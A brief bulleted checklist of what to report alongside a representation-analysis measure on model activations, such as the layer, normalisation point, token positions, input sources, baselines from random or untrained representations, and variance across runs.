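- the layer and its width, and whether the activations come from before or after normalisation
- the tokens or image positions that make up the rows, the tokeniser, and any averaging
- the source and number of the inputs, and the labels and examples per class if the measure uses them
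- the value for shuffled, random or untrained representations of the same size
- how much the value varies between samples of inputs and between training runs
- the task or outcome that the number is supposed to predict, if there is one
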